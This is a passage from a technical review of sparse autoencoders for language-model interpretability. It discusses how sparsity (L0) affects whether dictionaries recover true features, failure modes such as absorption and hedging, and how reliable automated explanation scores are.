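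Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether a different dictionary could describe the same activations just as economically. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most *k* out of *m* features, and that every set of *k* features occurs together in enough different proportions. They also require every dictionary they consider to keep different sparse codes clearly apart. Under these conditions, any other dictionary that rebuilds all the activations exactly must pay for it:

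- None can manage with fewer than *k* active features per input.
- None with the same number of entries can manage with *k*.
- A dictionary with fewer entries must use at least 2*k* on some inputs.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word that subtracts the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would allow shorter descriptions of the same scenes. They checked their theorems with the proof checker Lean.

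Real dictionaries are inexact and probably have far fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common features if its error is close to the lowest possible and it allows as many active latents as the model has active features. A tighter limit can merge features, which is one of the errors covered in the next section. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundredth as frequent as the first, a dictionary of 16,384 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 128 features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

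The theory predicts that dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, share many features. Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. Between 26 and 59 percent had a match in a dictionary trained on different texts, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis.

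We would expect such stability if one true set of features exists, but it isn't proof, because two dictionaries can contain the same errors. Embeddings may also differ from the token-by-token activations that people usually study with SAEs. Peng and colleagues name those activations as a natural next test.

### How many features the model uses at once

The conditions for recovery all depend on *k*, the number of features that the model itself has active at once. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas give these rough ranges when the constants are left out:

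| Features active in the model | Can linear probes read every feature? | Can sparse inference with the right dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 17 | Yes | Yes |
| 17 to 38 | The theory leaves this open | Yes |
| 38 to 545 | No | Yes |
| More than 545 | No | No guarantee |

These numbers depend heavily on the constants. The factor of two from the simulations would lower 545 to about 250. The construction in Garg and colleagues' proof, with an allowed error of 0.5, guarantees accurate probes for only four active features rather than 17. But the order of the ranges doesn't depend on these details. At some levels of activity, a sparse code can recover features that no set of linear probes can read reliably in every combination.

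Changing L0 doesn't move a model from one row to another. But L0 does affect whether training finds the right directions, and for that it should equal *k*, according to the theorem from Peng and colleagues. Nobody has measured *k* in a real language model, and it probably varies from token to token.

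## What goes wrong when a dictionary is too sparse or too dense?

On artificial data, researchers can count exactly how many features are active at once, so they can test what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from that number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the average count the true L0. Their SAEs recovered the features when L0 equaled the true L0, and learned wrong directions when it was lower or higher.

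### One feature spreads into the others

Their smallest model has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40 percent of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to appear with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. With its L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five directions correctly.

The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it limits only the average number of active latents. Although they started from the correct dictionary, training moved away from it. The latents for the four other features each picked up some of the shared companion's direction, but none of each other's. When the companion tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. When the companion was uncorrelated with the others, the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of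 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features at all.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

Suppose "blue" and "square" are features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Both are present on 30 percent of tokens, each is present alone on 10 percent, and neither is present on the remaining 50 percent. The dictionary has a latent for each feature but can use only one latent per token. The table shows how the squared error changes as the "blue" latent tilts toward "square".

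| Direction of the "blue" latent | Error on blue alone | Error on both together | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Tilted by 10° | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Tilted by 40° | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A small tilt adds error proportional to the square of the angle but removes error proportional to the angle itself, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for a simplified SAE. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE has active latents, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

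The proof predicts mixing whenever two features occur together, but in their experiments the SAEs mixed features only when the features were correlated. This is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's biases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature cleanly, and the decoder bias learned the second at its average strength of 0.2. If a bias supplies the average amount of a missing feature, the other latents can reduce the error further only by predicting when that feature is more or less common than usual.

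The same thing happened in a larger model with 50 features, 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were worst |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, but others that mixed features |

For comparison, the researchers built an SAE with the correct dictionary and let it use only five latents at a time. Its error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary had an error of 2.73.

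This undermines a standard way of judging SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest curve. In this model, the correct dictionary has higher error than one that blends the true features whenever L0 is below 11, so a training method that found the true features would look worse on the plot.

### When extra latents are allowed

If L0 is too high, reconstruction error no longer distinguishes the correct dictionary from incorrect ones. Suppose the correct dictionary has one latent for "blue" and one for "square", and each token may use two latents. A dictionary with the latents "blue minus a little square" and "square minus a little blue" also reconstructs every token perfectly. It needs both latents to represent blue alone, but the limit allows that, so training does not favor the correct pair.

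Training corrects an SAE that starts too dense more easily than one that starts too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model with an L0 that changed gradually to the correct value of 11. The SAEs that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because blended latents are a local minimum that training can't easily leave.

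### Overlap between decoder directions

Nobody can compare a language model's dictionary with its true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions will point slightly toward or away from each other. For a dictionary with *h* latents and decoder directions **w***ᵢ*, they calculate

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\right|$$

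This is the average similarity over all pairs of latents, ignoring sign. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. In Gemma-2-2b, where activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, random directions would give an average of about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same feature with a weight of 0.2, the average would rise to about 0.04.

In the 50-feature model, this measure was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a procedure that adjusts L0 during training to minimize the measure. It worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

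They report that the measure's curve can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and that it tracks probing performance less well when L0 is high. They recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, especially where no labeled test exists, such as in models of biology or chemistry. The measure could also give a wrong result if the model's own features overlap. Directions for "Paris" and "London" might be similar because the concepts are related, so even a correct dictionary would have some similarity that mixing didn't cause.

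### A bend near 200

The language-model tests used BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and varied only L0. They then trained probes that could use just a few latents each, on the benchmark of more than 100 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked near the same point. This supports the earlier prediction that probes limited to a few latents do best at an intermediate sparsity. Many published dictionaries for language models, including most of those for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right value for that layer is 200 to 250.

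The match is encouraging but less clean than on artificial data, where the correct L0 was at the lowest point of the similarity curve. In Gemma's layer 5, the lowest point is somewhere in a long flat region at higher L0, and probing performance peaks at the bend where the curve starts to rise. A bend is harder to locate objectively than a minimum. The differences in probing performance are also modest, with scores for 16-latent probes at layer 12 ranging only from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

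### A latent with a hole in it

Some faults have a different cause. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary with an L0 of 59, one latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

The direction of the "short" latent contained a small "starts with S" component. Because this latent fired about five times as strongly as the general one, it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation as the general latent does. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. The "short" latent had replaced the general latent for this one word, which the researchers call feature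 absorption.

Absorption happens when one feature always comes with another. Every token of "short" starts with S, so a correct dictionary needs two latents to describe it. If the "short" latent includes the direction for "starts with S", that latent alone reconstructs the token just as well. In the paper's simulation, a general feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and a specific one on 5 percent, always together with the general one. The SAE learned the absorbed version, which uses an average of 0.25 latents per input for the pair, instead of the correct version, which uses 0.30.

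Such a hole is easy to miss because the inputs that most strongly activate the S latent are all words that start with S, and they don't show that "short" is missing. Similarly, a latent that tracks deception could fail to activate on the cases that matter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. In denser dictionaries, which have a higher L0, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but produced more false alarms. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter. The latents did not match an ordinary linear probe at any L0.

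In the opposite case, the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, and calculate when it pays. Suppose *k* related concepts, such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", are active together, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by an amount α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents cost *k*λ. A single "fruit" latent costs λ plus an error of *k*α². The single latent is cheaper when

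$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If α is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.28 for ten, so a larger group collapses at a lower penalty. In simulations, the collapse happened within 15 percent of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

A dictionary can also have too few latents in total. *Feature Hedging* shows that a latent then mixes in features that have no latent of their own. In one test, a single latent had to represent a general feature and a specific one that occurred only alongside it. The latent learned mostly the general feature, plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. As in the "blue" and "square" example, a blend gives a lower average error than either pure direction. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because adding the specific feature did not make the latent fire more often.

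To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the extended and the original version. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. One added latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the added latent's direction responded to an HTML attribute that such links use.

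Hedging in Gemma-2-2b was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still present at 65,536 latents. L0 had only a minor effect on it. This doesn't contradict the other results on L0. The test measures only what changes when new latents are added, so it would not detect mixing among features that all have latents but can't all be active at once.

| Fault | Cause | Effect | Gets worse with |
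|---|---|---|---|
| L0 too low | Too few latents may be active on one token | Latents blend correlated features, even if each feature has a latent | Lower L0 |
| L0 too high | More latents may be active than needed | Several wrong dictionaries rebuild the input equally well | Higher L0 |
| Absorption | One feature always comes with another, and training rewards sparsity | A general latent is silent where a specific one fires | More latents, lower L0 |
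| Hedging | The dictionary has fewer latents than there are features | Latents blend in features that have no latent | Fewer latents |

Changing the width of a dictionary therefore exchanges one problem for another: a wider one has less hedging but more absorption.

### Thresholds that settle near the right value

JumpReLU SAEs may find a suitable L0 partly by themselves. On the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them with a wide range of penalties, and L0 tended to stay near the true value of 11 instead of falling steadily as the penalty grew. This depended on a training method from Anthropic in which the thresholds and the other weights adjust to each other.

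The benefit partly carried over to language models. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries had similar probing scores at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each latent, so some latents can require a stronger input to activate than others. This result and the experiments that started dense make a case for erring on the high side when the right L0 is uncertain, for example by starting too high and reducing L0 slowly.

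The older L1 penalty is a poor substitute. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on language-model activations, where many features are correlated, and reported that L1 weakened the latents by roughly a quarter at an L0 of about 22. Adding a penalty on squared values stabilized training, but it left more than 200 latents active and did not separate the features.

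### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption directly. In the design by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the first latents form a small dictionary that must rebuild the input without help from the rest. A larger dictionary contains the small one, and so on. The loss adds up the errors at all the sizes:

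$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. Training also includes an extra term that keeps latents from going silent.

In an SAE with 300 latents for a small model of children's stories, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the equivalent latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent keeps firing on "Lily" because the small nested dictionary has to reconstruct those tokens without the "Lily" latent.

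On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in activations (70 percent instead of 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar divide on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs ranked best on feature quality but the Matching Pursuit design had the best reconstruction. This is further evidence against choosing a design by reconstruction alone.

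However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they suffer more from hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave their errors less weight. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so the two can partly cancel. In Gemma-2-2b, giving each dictionary's errors about 75 percent of the weight of the next larger one's improved several benchmark scores, but not all. One set of weights probably can't suit every feature. Researchers still have to choose L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design doesn't guarantee the same features at different sparsity levels, or even in repeated training runs.

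### The shortest description

Another approach replaces sparsity with the length of the description a dictionary gives. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ask how many bits it would take to send one token's latents to someone who already has the dictionary. For a dictionary of *D* latents whose values take *B* bits each, the answer is at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

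The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. A published SAE for GPT-2 has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, so with 7 bits per value it needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 but need about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The shortest description is between these extremes, although the comparison slightly favors the SAE because it doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly.

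Description length can also discourage unnecessary latents for combinations. Suppose two features are each present on 10 percent of tokens, and consider adding a third latent for the two together:

| How often both are present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

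Sparsity favors the third latent in both cases, but description length favors it only when the features are strongly correlated. Even then, the shortest description isn't necessarily the most faithful, because the model might use the two features separately.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the shortest description used latents that resembled pen strokes. Latents in sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits, and those in denser ones looked like small fragments. The method is harder to apply to a language model. It compares dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, so, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note, it can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width.

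### A different number for each token

Several methods let L0 vary with the input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the number of active latents should depend on the complexity of the structure each input belongs to. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is, then sets the number of active latents within a fixed range based on that estimate. This method avoids training a separate SAE for each L0, but researchers still have to choose that range, and a complex text doesn't necessarily activate more features at every token.

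*SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to use for each input, together with the rest of the SAE. It uses more latents on more complex text and images. Its reconstruction is competitive with other designs at the same sparsity, but training takes more computation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe another method, which adds latents until the reconstruction is about as long as the original vector. This method assumes that features are as close to perpendicular as possible, and it tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

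All these methods choose the number of latents by reconstruction error or by a stand-in for complexity. This is a weakness because, as the 50-feature model shows, the wrong features can give a lower error.

Changing the encoder can improve a dictionary without changing its L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed the encoder to score latents by their angle to the activation vector. The average score of probes limited to one latent rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The gain was 8 to 11 points in repeat comparisons at L0 values of 10 and 160, so a poor encoder can limit a dictionary's performance at either sparsity.

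### Is there one true L0?

In artificial data, the true L0 depends on the dictionary as well as the data when the dictionary lacks room for every feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature model, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so the right L0 should depend on their width. The uniqueness theorems in the previous section don't remove this problem, since they assume a fixed limit on how many features are active.

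A single average L0 can also be wrong for many latents. In a BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 750, most decoder directions seemed less mixed than at an L0 of 200, but others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

The number of active features probably varies between tokens and layers too. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained a model with sparsely active neurons. The first two layers were the least active, and far more neurons fired on the first few tokens of a text than on later ones. Neurons are not features, but a constant number of active features would be surprising when the number of active neurons varies this much.

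Even for one token, the number of features counted may depend on the threshold researchers choose. Features in the simulations are either clearly present or absent, but in a real model many could be weakly present. If the strongest feature in a vector had strength 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, a threshold of 0.1 would count ten features and a threshold of 0.01 would count 100, and neither would be the true count. In recordings from monkeys, measured sparseness also depended on the definition of "active". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about latents, and counts only as many as are needed to reach a set share of the total activation.

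Some things a model represents may not be countable as active features. It isn't clear, for example, whether a behavior that varies along many dimensions should count as one active feature or dozens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes a behavior of this kind that often occurs with a simple cue, such as a particular word. Under an L1 penalty, the sparse code keeps the cue and loses most of the behavior, because the behavior is spread over many small values that the penalty removes.

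The best L0 also differs between measurements. Single latents detected first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 100, while probes that combined several latents did best near 200. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the dictionaries differed in type and training, but a probe with 16 latents can also combine partial detectors that would be useless alone. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) used a related sparse code and scored how well the code distinguishes meanings. For a Llama model, the score barely changed over a wide range of *k*. A Gemma model still scored high with only four active directions, while a DeepSeek model needed more.

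A single true L0 is therefore best seen as an approximation that works when features are clear-cut and the dictionary is wide enough. Even without a single true value, L0 can be too low, because blending features lowers the error whenever a token has more active features than the dictionary may use. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on these two small models, there is good reason to avoid an L0 far below 200 when probing with several latents, but no reason to assume that 200 is right for a larger model or a wider dictionary.

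## Do sparser dictionaries give better explanations of a model?

For probes that combine several latents, the best L0 in two small models was close to 200. People who read latents one at a time have usually preferred a lower L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, reports that earlier researchers found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200.

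### The case for a low L0

People have limited attention. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that a dictionary with exactly one latent for every concept could still be useless to a reader if thousands of latents were active on each input.

The burden grows faster when researchers trace a circuit, a network of latents in successive layers that together produce some output. If 50 latents are active on a token in each of two layers, there are 2,500 possible links between them. With 200 in each layer, there are 40,000, and links between different tokens add more. Most of these links will be too weak to matter, but researchers still have to identify the ones that do.

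Latents in a sparse dictionary should also have narrower meanings. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 at an L0 of 50, but on one in 20 at an L0 of 820. A latent that fires less often is usually easier to describe. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) add in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* that latents often start to fire together for unrelated features when researchers relax the sparsity limit.

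### How a language model grades an explanation

Nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers get a language model to describe each latent and then test whether the description predicts when the latent fires. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the details of SAEBench's version:

1. The researchers collect 15 passages of 21 tokens that activate the latent. Ten are among those that activate it most strongly, and the other five are a sample that favors stronger activations.
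2. The language model reads these passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description.
3. It then gets 14 new passages without marks. Four come from the same two groups and ten are random.
4. Using only the description, it lists the passages that it expects to activate the latent. The score is the fraction of the 14 that it gets right.

If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "none" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a typical score is less impressive than it looks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 for one published dictionary, which is a bit under halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

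The score from a fixed answer also changes with L0, because a latent that fires more often is more likely to be active in a random passage. The table gives rough figures for 16,384 latents, assuming that they all fire equally often and independently from token to token.

| L0 | Random passages that activate the latent | Score from the best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 67% |
| 320 | 34% | 53% |
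| 820 | 66% | 76% |

Real latents vary widely in how often they fire, and most fire less often than average, so the true shift is probably smaller. Still, when scores fall as L0 rises, part of the drop may come from the test getting harder rather than the latents becoming less readable.

### Scores at different values of L0

Gao and colleagues found that latents are harder to explain when more of them are active. They used an older method that describes a latent by a pattern of tokens. The method then tests the pattern on new text, measuring what fraction of its predictions are right (precision) and what fraction of the real activations it predicts (recall), as Karvonen and colleagues explain. Descriptions in ordinary language can cover much more than token patterns, but newer tests mostly support the same conclusion.

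Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. They conclude that a lower L0 often makes latents easier to interpret, while a higher one improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, with L0 from about 50 to 820. Explanation scores were highest at the low end of that range and declined gradually as L0 rose. On Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries tended to score lower with 128 active latents than with 32.

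Work on image models suggests that sparsity can help even when the number of active latents stays fixed. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) added penalties to TopK SAEs, including the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which is smaller when a few latents carry most of the activity. In nearly every setting, the latents became more monosemantic, meaning each responded more consistently to a single concept, and reconstruction stayed about as good.

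But a higher L0 doesn't have to make latents less readable. Balagansky and colleagues trained one SAE to rebuild each activation from its strongest latent alone, from its strongest two, and so on up to 128. The loss is the average error over all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\|x-\hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses the *j* strongest latents. Each latent therefore has to be useful without help from weaker ones. This SAE's explanation score was almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, and it rebuilt activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for each number. The result comes from one model and an automated judge, but it suggests that the usual decline is partly a product of the training method.

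All of these differences are modest, and the scores are noisy. Chanin ran the same test on the same dictionary five times and calculated that a difference of less than 0.016 between two single runs is not reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did, on all four scoring methods and both models they tried. For one method on a small model, the draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores and the SAE's design for less than 7 percent.

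Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual latents. With three of the four methods, the ten or twenty best latents on one draw overlapped with the best on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't vary L0, so we can't use their result to compare its effect with the effects of these choices. The decline at higher L0 is believable because several groups found it in averages over many latents, but one latent's score is a poor reason to trust or reject that latent.

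### Narrow latents that are not separate concepts

An average over latents also gives equal weight to latents that carry very different amounts of activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* divided the latents in each dictionary into four groups by their average share of the total activity. For each latent, a judge read the explanation and ranked three passages by how strongly they would activate the latent. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six.

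The judge was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the others. The gap was small overall, but it was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK. Sparser dictionaries also tended to concentrate more of their activity in a few latents in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design on GPT-2 Small. Lowering L0 might therefore make the average latent clearer while giving more weight to the least clear latents. These are only correlations, and the Gated and JumpReLU designs had no significant gap, perhaps because their L0 was high.

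The same work describes feature sharding, in which latents look narrower than they are. For example, a dictionary might split "color" into several latents that each fire only in a certain context. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word on most prompts. Someone who read only the activating texts would write two clear explanations and miss that the latents have nearly the same effect.

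### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary fails to rebuild part of the activation, and that part has no explanation at all. Its size is usually expressed as a fraction of the variance:

$$\text{unexplained fraction} = \frac{\text{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

For a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64, Balagansky and colleagues measured an unexplained fraction of about 14 percent.

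To measure how much this matters to the model, SAEBench uses the older scale of faithfulness mentioned earlier, on which deleting the activation scores zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0-H^*}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here *H*<sub>orig</sub> is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, *H*\* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and *H*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the score is 97.5 percent, even though using the rebuilt activations lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 18 percent on a typical prediction.

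Wang and colleagues found high scores on this test at every L0, with slightly higher scores as L0 rose. These results are therefore weak evidence for choosing any particular L0.

In several SAEBench tests, Karvonen and colleagues change a few latents and then add the original reconstruction error back, because leaving it out could disturb the model. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the latents, but the model then behaves normally partly because of the error, which nobody has explained. A circuit traced this way could look simple because much of the computation passes through the error, and a lower L0 usually makes the error larger.

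Nobody has a list of the features missing from a real model's dictionary, but researchers can make one for artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once, matching the SAEs' L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all recovered features were among the most common.

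The compressed-sensing formula from earlier, without its constant, gives about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, so the data in this test are close to the limit of what any method could decode. But that limit doesn't explain the whole failure, because when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains rare features, which may be the ones that people overseeing a model most want to find.

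### A circle cut into pieces

Some things that a model represents vary continuously, and their activation vectors lie along a curve or surface called a feature manifold. Suppose a model represents compass direction as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing north, east, south and west can reconstruct every point exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the nearest latent must approximate each point alone, and the error depends on how many latents there are around the circle.

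| Latents on the circle | Active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 |

If each active latent adds a penalty of λ to the loss, using 24 latents one at a time gives a lower loss than using four in pairs when λ is above 0.006. With only eight latents available, λ has to be above 0.05. A higher penalty or a wider dictionary therefore makes an SAE more likely to cut the circle into pieces.

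*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on a circle like this one and found that they could lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with more latents that each fired less often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to capture a manifold. A small group of latents can together represent the whole manifold, like the four compass points, or each latent can cover one small region. In their experiments, SAEs mixed the two and recovered continuous structures poorly, a result they call dilution.

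Explanation scores would probably be higher for latents that each cover a small range of directions. A latent that fires only near north-northeast is easier to describe than one that fires at varying strengths for half the compass. But 24 good descriptions would not show that the latents form a circle, or which ones are neighbors.

The kernel theory discussed earlier predicts that a readout needs fewer examples to learn a smooth function from broad, overlapping units than from narrow ones. The four compass latents are broad and overlapping, each active for half of all directions, whereas each of the 24 pieces covers only 15 degrees. The manifold studies support the theory only indirectly, because they show that sparsity pushes SAEs toward narrow pieces but not that a probe learns smooth quantities better from a denser dictionary. In the compass example, the broad code needs only one more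 active latent than the narrow one, so representing a smooth quantity may require broader latents without a much higher L0 for the whole dictionary.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, are another poor fit for a sparse code. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that some of them have clear functions. In the last layer of one model, 20 percent of the dense latents (21 latents, each firing on more than a tenth of tokens) raised or lowered the model's scores for next tokens starting with a particular letter. Some letters had several latents of this type, dense or not, including broad ones for "b" and narrower ones for "br".

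The usual explanation methods are badly suited to such latents because the texts that activate them may have no topic in common, only a possible next word. Shu and colleagues describe an alternative that compares a latent's direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the words the latent promotes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that explanations are also hard to score when a latent fires almost all the time, because there are almost no passages where it is inactive on which to test for false positives.

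The layer had about 105 dense latents, enough to make up half of the active latents on an average token at an L0 of 20. A strict limit, or a penalty on frequent latents like the one in Gemma Scope 2, could therefore remove real information along with noise. But the first-letter latents don't support the idea that smooth quantities need denser codes, because a first letter is a category. These latents are dense because the model is often preparing to choose a word.

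### Good scores from untrained models

Explanation scores don't reliably measure what a model has learned, because they often aren't low for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, every weight was replaced with a random number, but each weight matrix kept its mean and variance. In the larger models, the scores for these copies were close to those for the trained model. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

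A likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and "fires on this word" is an easy explanation to score. The latents did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, they mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens.

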